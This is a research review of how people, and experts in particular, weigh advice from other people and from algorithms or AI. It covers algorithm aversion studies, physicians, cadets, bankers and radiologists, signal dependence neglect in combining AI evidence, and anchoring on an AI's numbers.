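The more accurate students gave distant advice less weight in both experiments. Yaniv suggests that they concluded the adviser must be wrong, while the others thought the mistake might be their own. Distant advice could still move an estimate by more years, despite its lower WOA. With real estimates, the more accurate students moved roughly 8 years toward near advice and 16 toward distant advice.

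Other researchers have found different patterns. Jaquiery notes that Hütter and Ache found that people gave more weight to distant advice. In the flight-distance experiments of Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, students gave the most weight to advice that was moderately far from their own estimates, since they often took near advice as confirmation and kept their answer. Discounting distant advice is reasonable for someone who knows the subject well, because a large gap is then more likely to reflect the adviser's error. But an expert who is badly wrong will tend to dismiss the advice that could correct them.

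People also take more advice on difficult questions. In an experiment that Jaquiery reviews, Gino and Moore had people estimate a person's weight from a clear or blurry photograph, and those who saw the blurry one discounted advice less. Wang and Du found the same with photographs of coins in a jar. People's lower confidence accounted for the whole effect of difficulty in Wang and Du's data and part of it in Gino and Moore's. Confidence also matters when the task stays the same. In experiments, making people anxious lowered their confidence and led them to take more advice, while making people feel powerful led them to take less.

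Lower confidence is a good reason to give advice more weight only if the adviser is better placed to answer. If both people are judging the same blurry photograph, for example, the adviser's error will probably be larger too, and the best weight to give the advice may not change.

People also give advice more weight when they pay for it. Gino (2008) used a coin flip to decide whether participants paid for advice or got the same advice free, and those who paid used it more. Participants also gave more weight to advice with a higher price. People may take a high price as a sign of quality, but quality can't explain the effect of paying when a coin flip decided who paid. Those who paid probably wanted to get their money's worth. Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004) found a similar effect when judges had to promise a specially trained adviser a share of their possible winnings. Judges followed the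 advice more closely if they had settled the share before seeing the advice.

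## Do people, and experts in particular, treat an AI's estimate differently from a person's?

People usually move less than halfway toward another person's advice, so when they give an AI's estimate little weight, they may be discounting it as they would any advice rather than distrusting AI. To test this, researchers show everyone the same estimate but tell some people it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. Many of these algorithms were simple statistical models or averages, not what people would now call AI.

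### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked why forecasters often prefer a person's judgment to a statistical model's, even though the models are usually more accurate. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how past MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A model predicted the same ranks from the same information. One group first made 15 predictions and learned the true results, another saw the model's predictions and the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for 10 more students.

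In five studies with 2,367 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm's predictions were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They found this whether the forecaster was the participant or someone else. They attribute it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They call the reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

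Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran judge-advisor experiments in which only the label on the advice differed between groups. People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

| Estimate | Participants | WOA, "algorithm" | WOA, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
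| A song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, with a single human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A person's age, with a single human adviser | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Other researchers did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues asked 119 of them to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and these researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

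People may also infer accuracy from a label, so these differences don't necessarily reflect a liking for algorithms as such. In the age experiment, participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and that the human adviser was one of those people. It therefore made sense to give the algorithm more weight, and the researchers calculated that the right weights were 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. Participants did give the algorithm more weight than the person, but they fell short of the right weight by 0.66 for the algorithm and only 0.26 for the person.

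The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the groups that had seen no predictions either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues never showed their participants how accurate the algorithm had been, so none of them had seen it make a mistake. They also repeated the no-feedback version of one of the earlier studies, in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. 88% of participants chose to base their bonus on the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgment.

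The way researchers measure reliance may also affect the results. People who must choose one source for all ten forecasts cannot give each source partial weight, so someone who would give the model a weight of 0.4 may appear to reject it completely. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that feedback had the opposite effect in time-series research, where forecasters extend a run of past values such as monthly sales. In those studies, people favoured algorithms after feedback and human forecasts without it. Harvey and De Baets suggest this may be because the time-series studies measured advice taking, while the others asked people to choose a source.

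People may also judge algorithms more harshly than human advisers when they have only read about the adviser's errors. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla told some participants that their adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This information increased reliance on a human adviser more than on an algorithm, particularly in reporting decisions, where people feel more pressure to justify their judgment.

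### Forecasts by national-security professionals

The participants in the studies so far were mostly students and online workers. In Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 US national-security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Most of the professionals were government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, then saw advice and answered again. The researchers said the advice came from either an algorithm or people (for the forecasts, participants in a forecasting tournament).

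The lay people gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals heavily discounted both, giving advice less than the 30% weight that Logg and colleagues regard as typical. People who said they were more familiar with algorithms also gave less weight to advice from either source, but the difference between professionals and lay people remained after the researchers accounted for this.

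When the advice came from people, lay people and professionals made about equally accurate final forecasts. When it came from the algorithm, the lay people were more accurate. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy because they discounted the algorithm, but this is based on the three events below. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

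| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016 | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| The UK formally begins leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

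Someone who copied the advice would have averaged a score of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% every time. If the sanctions had come a week later, the average would have been 0.18. Whether moving toward this advice helped therefore depended a lot on a person's first estimates and on the timing of one event. The experiment shows that the professionals made little use of the advice, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy people usually lose by doing so.

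The groups differed in more than expertise. The professionals were older on average, 67 of the 70 were men, and their prize was an iPad rather than the $10 offered to the other group.

### What people say they prefer and what they do

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants in total, to find out when people prefer AI to humans. They propose that people prefer AI if they think AI is more capable than a human at the task and if the task doesn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions, but a medical decision usually doesn't meet the second because patients want the doctor to consider their particular case.

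To test this, coders rated each task on both dimensions. One analysis split the tasks at the median ratings. People preferred AI by 0.20 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.36 to 0.70 in the other three combinations. But results varied greatly even among the tasks most favourable to AI. The researchers expect 80% of new studies of such tasks to find effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find aversion to AI.

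People were also more likely to favour AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour, according to *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a summary by MIT Sloan, whose university was involved in the research. People may rate an AI system highly and then not use it, but this comparison doesn't prove that, because the studies also differed in their tasks and participants. The meta-analysis covers restaurant robots, computer-written news and job interviews as well as advice, and its articles date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

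In two studies reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people's preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Asking experts whether they would rather consult a colleague or an AI system may therefore reveal little about how far they will move their own estimates after seeing the AI's.

### Danish physicians and an equally accurate test

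Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, and gave them descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions before and after receiving more evidence. Some received an AI prediction, and others received the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test that physicians commonly use. The researchers made the prediction and the test equally accurate.

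Physicians revised their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. If that third didn't revise their beliefs at all, and every physician would have responded equally to the dipstick, then the other two-thirds revised theirs only about 12% less for the AI than they would have for the dipstick. The real pattern is surely less simple, but the 41% may mostly reflect a minority who hardly used the AI.

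Huang and colleagues linked the responses to administrative data and found that these physicians worked in clinics that used less technology, but practised and prescribed similarly to the other physicians. This suggests that their reluctance had more to do with their attitude to new tools than with how they practise medicine.

The comparison is stricter than in most experiments because the dipstick gives a fair standard for how much evidence of this quality should change a physician's mind. But it compares the AI with a familiar instrument, not a human colleague. Physicians have years of experience with dipsticks and may have doubted the AI's stated accuracy. If so, they might be just as cautious about any unfamiliar test.

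The physicians who used the AI also made mistakes. They treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they were not, and when they saw the AI's prediction alongside a redundant signal, they didn't allow for the overlap. In this experiment, the AI led to more antibiotic prescriptions. Some physicians can therefore underuse a tool that others misuse, and persuading more of them to adopt it would not solve the misuse.

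### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets are future officers, so they are better described as trainees than experts.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then usually saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

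| Average switching rate by type of adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither the cadets nor the public responded significantly differently to the AI and the human. The cadets switched less overall and considered how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did. Elsewhere, Kahn and colleagues give overall switching rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages.

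The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. For the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of 8% and 18%, after adjusting for AI background and performance in the practice rounds.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and call these rejections algorithm aversion. This interpretation is doubtful. Their analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

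The cadets' training may explain why they were harder to mislead, but the experiment cannot show this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%.

### Bankers and chatbots as advisers

In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the human advisers were ordinary participants, and people may respond differently to professionals. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites earlier research in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to an algorithm's. The results of a field experiment at a large German savings bank are consistent with this.

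In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers to assess personal loans before and after seeing an AI's risk rating. The bankers revised their assessments toward the AI's but did not always follow it. Their final recommendations on whether to invest matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about as accurate as the AI's.

The researchers then gave 130 of the bank's customers €100 for each of ten loans and asked them to decide whether to invest, before and after receiving advice. They told customers that the advice came from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker. The advice was the same in the last two cases, but in the last one the researchers didn't mention the AI.

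On four of the ten loans, the AI alone and the banker working with the AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when a banker was involved. After accounting for customers' first decisions and differences in the advice, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points across all ten loans. The effect was stronger for riskier loans.

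Customers followed the advice about equally often whether or not they knew that the banker had used AI, so they don't seem to have reasoned that a banker and an AI together would be more accurate than either alone. Yang and colleagues conclude from a further online experiment that a human adviser mainly increased emotional trust. The bank customers had seen an accuracy rate for the AI but not for the banker, which could have made the AI less appealing, but the online experiment matched the descriptions more closely and gave similar results.

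All these advisers gave a number or a recommendation, but a chatbot can also discuss the question. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion.

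People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and was more likely to give facts and reasons. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They were £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice.

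One reason may be that, when they suggested an amount, the chatbot and the human advisers suggested nearly the same one on average (£36.7 and £35.9). The chatbot also endorsed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers in 47%. An adviser who agrees with people may earn high ratings without changing their minds. However, the statistical evidence for no effect was only weak to moderate. A donation also has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people would follow a chatbot too much or too little on a factual question.

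### Does expertise predict discounting?

Experience with a task seems to make people less willing to take advice from any source. Logg and colleagues saw this among the professionals they studied, and they cite an experiment in which attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts. Discounting advice can lead to worse performance, though it doesn't always. In a 1986 study that Dietvorst and colleagues mention, people with more knowledge of the subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and performed worse as a result.

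There is much less evidence that expertise leads people to distrust AI in particular. The national-security professionals discounted human advice as well, the bankers moved toward the AI's ratings, and the cadets cared more about how an adviser had been tested than about whether it was human. The Danish physicians discounted the AI specifically, but Huang and colleagues had no lay group for comparison. The physicians who ignored the AI also tended to work in clinics that used little technology.

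Experience with particular tools may therefore be a better predictor of how experts treat an AI's estimate than knowledge of the subject. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to have the same effect. In the West Point study, people's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong AI advice, and in Logg and colleagues' experiment, people who were more familiar with algorithms took less advice from them. An expert who has used a tool for years has had the chance to learn when to trust it, which general knowledge of how such tools work cannot provide.

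## How do experts combine an AI estimate with what they know themselves?

Experts who combine an AI's estimate with their own have to allow for the evidence the two share, which the Danish physicians failed to do. An experiment with professional radiologists provides more detail on this problem. The radiologists looked at the same X-rays as an AI system but sometimes also had the patient's notes.

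### Chest X-rays with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients.

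All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

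The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It predicted the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. The participants knew this and had to answer a question about it correctly before they could start.

Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York assessed all 324 patients using the X-ray and the history. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

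The researchers needed a radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI to see how it changed their mind. The 33 Vietnamese radiologists read 60 X-rays four times each, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 participants read 50 X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 participants saw each patient only once. Memory doesn't seem to have distorted the repeated readings, because AI predictions from an earlier session had no detectable effect on later assessments.

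### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the probability of ranking a random patient with the abnormality above a random patient without it, which was 0.85 for the AI. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided reports raised this to 0.88, so the reports contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

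The radiologists could have improved a good deal with the AI's help. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their accuracy stayed the same. Without AI or clinical history, their probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points away from the panel's verdict, counted as 0% or 100%. The AI increased this distance by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, while the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

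On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability close to zero, but they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped when the radiologists had been unsure on their own, but hurt their performance when they had been confident that an abnormality was absent.

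Some of the apparent harm to confident radiologists' accuracy may be due to chance. A radiologist who gives an unusually low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next, with or without AI. This will look like a loss of accuracy because most of the patients did not have the abnormality. Grouping the cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so the evidence of harm from uncertain predictions is stronger.

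Someone who knows how reliable the AI is and updates correctly will not, on average, do worse after seeing its prediction, since they could always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have combined the evidence wrongly.

### Estimating the two weights

Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists update with an equation in log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

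log-odds with AI = d × own log-odds without AI + b × evidence from the AI

Here, d is the weight radiologists give their own judgment, which already includes the base rate, and b is the weight they give the AI's evidence. Someone who updates correctly has d = 1 and b = 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to their own.

The equation allows for two errors. Automation neglect is underweighting the AI's information relative to one's own, so that b is smaller than d. Signal dependence neglect is treating one's own evidence and the AI's as independent when they partly rest on the same data. A radiologist who makes this second error counts the AI's evidence in full, including the part they have already seen on the X-ray.

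The researchers took each radiologist's own log-odds from the report the radiologist gave without the AI. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from that report and the AI's prediction. The AI's additional evidence is the difference between the model's prediction and the radiologist's unaided report. To represent a radiologist who ignores the overlap, the researchers instead compared the AI's prediction with the base rate. They used 11,420 pairs of assessments to test which version best explained the reports that radiologists gave with the AI. Because a single report is noisy, they also used other radiologists' reports on the same patient to estimate the weights.

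| Overlap that radiologists allow for | Weight on AI (b) | Weight on own judgment (d) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Within the same abnormality | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Across all abnormalities | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version with no allowance for overlap fits far better than the others. With a weight of 0.26, evidence from the AI that should double the odds of an abnormality raises them by only about 20%. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also ignored its overlap with their own.

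The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than these figures suggest. When the researchers first adjusted each radiologist's reports to match how often the panel found the abnormality, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgment, so in this analysis radiologists underweighted both almost equally. The model that ignores overlap still fitted best, so signal dependence neglect has stronger support. But the researchers compared full neglect only with models that account for the overlap correctly, so they can't tell whether radiologists accounted for a small part of it.

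Radiologists might put too little weight on the AI because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. Only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. In a follow-up study of fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Overconfidence could also explain why the radiologists' two weights were so much closer after calibration.

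The weights also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom became more accurate with the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gain more.

### Why ignoring the overlap does harm

Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality. For each of two patients, a radiologist alone estimates a 20% chance of it and an AI estimates 50%. In base-2 log-odds, these estimates are −2 and 0, so the AI's estimate reflects 2 units of evidence for the abnormality.

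With the first patient, the radiologist saw nothing unusual, and the AI's prediction rests on a faint sign that the radiologist missed. All of the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist, so the right estimate is −2 + 2 = 0, or 50%. With the second patient, the AI's prediction rests on a shadow that the radiologist also saw. The shadow by itself raises the probability from 20% to 50%, but the radiologist also read notes that lowered it back to 20%. The AI's prediction adds no new evidence, so the right estimate is still 20%.

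| | New evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 20% | 20% |
| AI alone | 50% | 50% |
| Correct combination | 50% | 20% |
| Overlap ignored, b = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Overlap ignored, b = 0.26 | 26% | 26% |

If we take d as 1 for simplicity, a radiologist who ignores overlap and has b = 0.26 ends up at 26% for both patients. The weight of advice (WOA) is 0.2 in each case, but it should be 1 for the first patient and 0 for the second, so the revision improves the first estimate and makes the second worse.

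Automation neglect alone would not cause this harm. A radiologist who counts only the AI's new evidence, but gives it too little weight, adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If this small adjustment changes their decision, the correct, larger one would have changed it too, so the AI can only lead them to a decision that the full evidence supports. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for d = 1, which is close to their main estimate of 0.88. It no longer holds if d differs from 1 or if b is larger than d, because the radiologist can then overreact to the AI and make the wrong decision.

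Giving the AI little weight limits the harm from signal dependence neglect but does not prevent it. The radiologists' decisions implied that they typically considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed diagnosis, so follow-up makes sense above a probability of one third. If the notes had left the second patient at 30% instead of 20%, the repeated evidence would have raised the estimate to 38%, and the radiologist would have recommended a follow-up that the evidence did not justify.

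Ignoring the overlap can lead someone to revise in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow that would usually lead the AI to predict an 80% chance of an abnormality, but the AI predicts 40%. The radiologist should revise downward, even though 40% seems to be evidence for an abnormality when the panel found the two main types in only about 15% of cases. In the experiment, when the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

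To test this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what would happen if the radiologist ignored the overlap. The table shows how much the AI changed the average distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of assessments | Observed | Model with both errors | Model with automation neglect only | Correct updating |
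|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 | −8.5 |

Only the model with both errors predicts that the AI makes radiologists less accurate in the last two rows. But it greatly understates the improvement in the first row, where the model with automation neglect alone is closer. So it explains when the AI does harm better than how much it helps. The researchers preregistered the experiment, but they did not specify this model or its tests in advance.

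The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a probability near zero, so they were not simply reporting the higher of their own probability and the AI's. Someone might do that out of reluctance to rule out an abnormality, perhaps for fear of being sued, and would also become less accurate when the AI is unsure.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on the same ideas. In its model, the effect of AI assistance depends on how much information the AI adds to what the person already knows and on how far the person neglects the correlation between the two. An accurate AI that mostly repeats an expert's evidence adds little, and it can still mislead an expert who neglects that correlation.

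### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues next calculated who should assess each X-ray, given how radiologists behave. The AI makes a prediction for every patient, and that prediction determines whether the case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or a radiologist who does. The best choice balances the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient.

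For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and they should decide most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that an abnormality is absent, radiologists do better with its help, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is unsure, radiologists are more accurate without it. The most accurate division of cases would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having them read every X-ray unassisted.

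If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance. The conclusion therefore depends on how well people use the AI, and training might change that. The participants had seen an instructional video, figures on the AI's performance and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. About 60% had used radiology AI before, but they had little time to learn when this system tended to be wrong. An expert who uses the same tool for years might handle the overlap better, or might get used to ignoring it.

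The choice of panel also affects the result. When accuracy is measured against the other participants' average judgment instead of the Mount Sinai panel's, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether the participants had the clinical history. Its effect on radiologists without the history also becomes harmful, increasing their average error by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. The case for letting the AI decide alone therefore depends on whose judgment is the standard, though this doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because a standard based on unaided participants probably favours unaided judgments.

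CheXpert is also several years old and used only the image. A newer system that reads the clinical history could supply more of what radiologists contributed here, but its evidence would then overlap even more with theirs. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI, which can do more than give a probability. Their calculation also treats each abnormality separately, but in practice a radiologist who has to check an X-ray for one abnormality will see the rest of it too, so automating the other checks saves less time.

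Finally, radiologists might behave differently once they know how the cases are divided. If they receive only the cases the AI was unsure about, they can infer something about its prediction without seeing it.

In the fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also conclude that the AI should decide the cases in which it is confident, but they would show its predictions to the people who decide the rest, although doing so added only a negligible benefit. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment, has since argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists. He made the argument in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, published in the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

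### A constant weight on the algorithm

People can also go wrong by giving an algorithm the same weight in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this "naïve advice weighting" in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their online experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to average its prediction with their own using a roughly constant weight. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

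For example, suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 units and a manager predicts 140. If the manager knows about a promotion that will sell another 40 units, and the algorithm's data doesn't include it, the best forecast is 140. If the manager is just guessing, it may be best to stay at 100. A manager who always gives the algorithm half the weight predicts 120 in both situations. That follows the algorithm too closely in the first and not closely enough in the second, so no single weight is right for both.

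Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they told participants which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it arrived at its predictions. This helped people judge when to depart from the algorithm and reduced their error by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging the algorithm's prediction with their own and adjust it only for information the algorithm lacked, which reduced the error by 34%. For example, a manager given a prediction of 100 would add 40 if there was a promotion the algorithm didn't know about, and otherwise leave the number alone.

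The second remedy resembles an earlier proposal in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they alone know, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves for simplified models that this leads to more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. People who estimate only the adjustment have fewer chances to make mistakes about things the algorithm has already taken into account.

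Both remedies require people to separate what they know from what the algorithm has already taken into account. This is easier with a planned promotion than with an X-ray, where a radiologist cannot tell which features of the image led to the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues' participants knew that the AI had used the X-ray and not the clinical history, but they still treated its prediction as independent evidence. A list of the AI's inputs may therefore not be enough for experts who use much of the same evidence.

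## Do experts' numerical judgments anchor on the AI's number?

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, but many researchers worry about the opposite problem, that experts who have seen an AI's number cannot disregard it even when it is wrong. An AI's estimate usually carries information, so experts who move towards it are anchoring only if they move further than that information justifies.

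### How a number can pull a judgment

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) reports that people who saw 10 estimated 25% and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. People should have ignored the wheel, since it had nothing to do with Africa, but a 55-point difference between its numbers produced a 20-point difference between their estimates.

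Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. One is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number and move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Because a range of values usually seems plausible, they stop too early. For example, a physician who would accept any risk between 10% and 30% might stop near 30% after seeing 60%, and near 10% after seeing 2%.

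The other explanation is selective accessibility. When people consider whether a number could be right, they mainly think of evidence that fits it, and then base their own estimate on that evidence. A pathologist who wonders whether 60% of the cells in an image are tumour cells may pay most attention to areas dense with tumour cells.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. More time and effort should help people who adjust too little, while people who recall one-sided evidence need to look for reasons the number might be wrong. Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, use a theory that combines both explanations, in which people adjust further when they are sure which direction to move in.

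### Estate agents, judges and dice

Experts can anchor too. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents in Arizona inspect a house that a professional had appraised at $74,900. The agents all received the same information except for the list price, which was $83,900 for some (12% above the appraisal) and $65,900 for others (12% below). Agents given the higher price valued the house at $75,190 on average, and those given the lower price valued it at $67,811. The gap between these valuations was 41% of the gap between the list prices, compared with 48% for students. Few agents named the list price as a main consideration.

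However, sellers usually set a list price with some knowledge of the market, so an agent has a reason to move toward it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) removed that reason by asking German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter in a hypothetical case after throwing dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave about eight. Participants knew that the demand was random, so this is anchoring in the strict sense.

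*The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review of research on several professions, describes a similar result with judges who set damages for a serious injury. Some of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because it was supposedly worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others awarded $1,249,000. The review also reports that judges' sentences tend to follow the prosecutor's demand. This is weaker evidence of anchoring in real trials, because the prosecutor may know what similar offenders have received.

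### Why following an AI may not be anchoring

An AI's estimate, like a list price and unlike a dice roll, can carry information about the true value. An expert who moves toward it may therefore be anchoring, using that information, or both, and we can't tell which from the movement alone.

Collins makes this argument against a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched this claim. In the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 test predictions, which left it 58% accurate. In a second experiment, it was about 60% accurate. When the AI was wrong, workers without it did better, and the researchers took this as evidence that anchoring harms decisions.

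Collins replies that the workers had good reason to follow the AI. Suppose a worker who is right 60% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 85% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and passes and fails are equally common, the AI will be right in 79% of these disagreements. If the AI is really 58% accurate, it will be right in only 48% of them, but the workers could not know this. To do as well as the unaided group when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it entirely. But they did much better than the unaided group when the AI was right, so following it made little difference to their overall accuracy.

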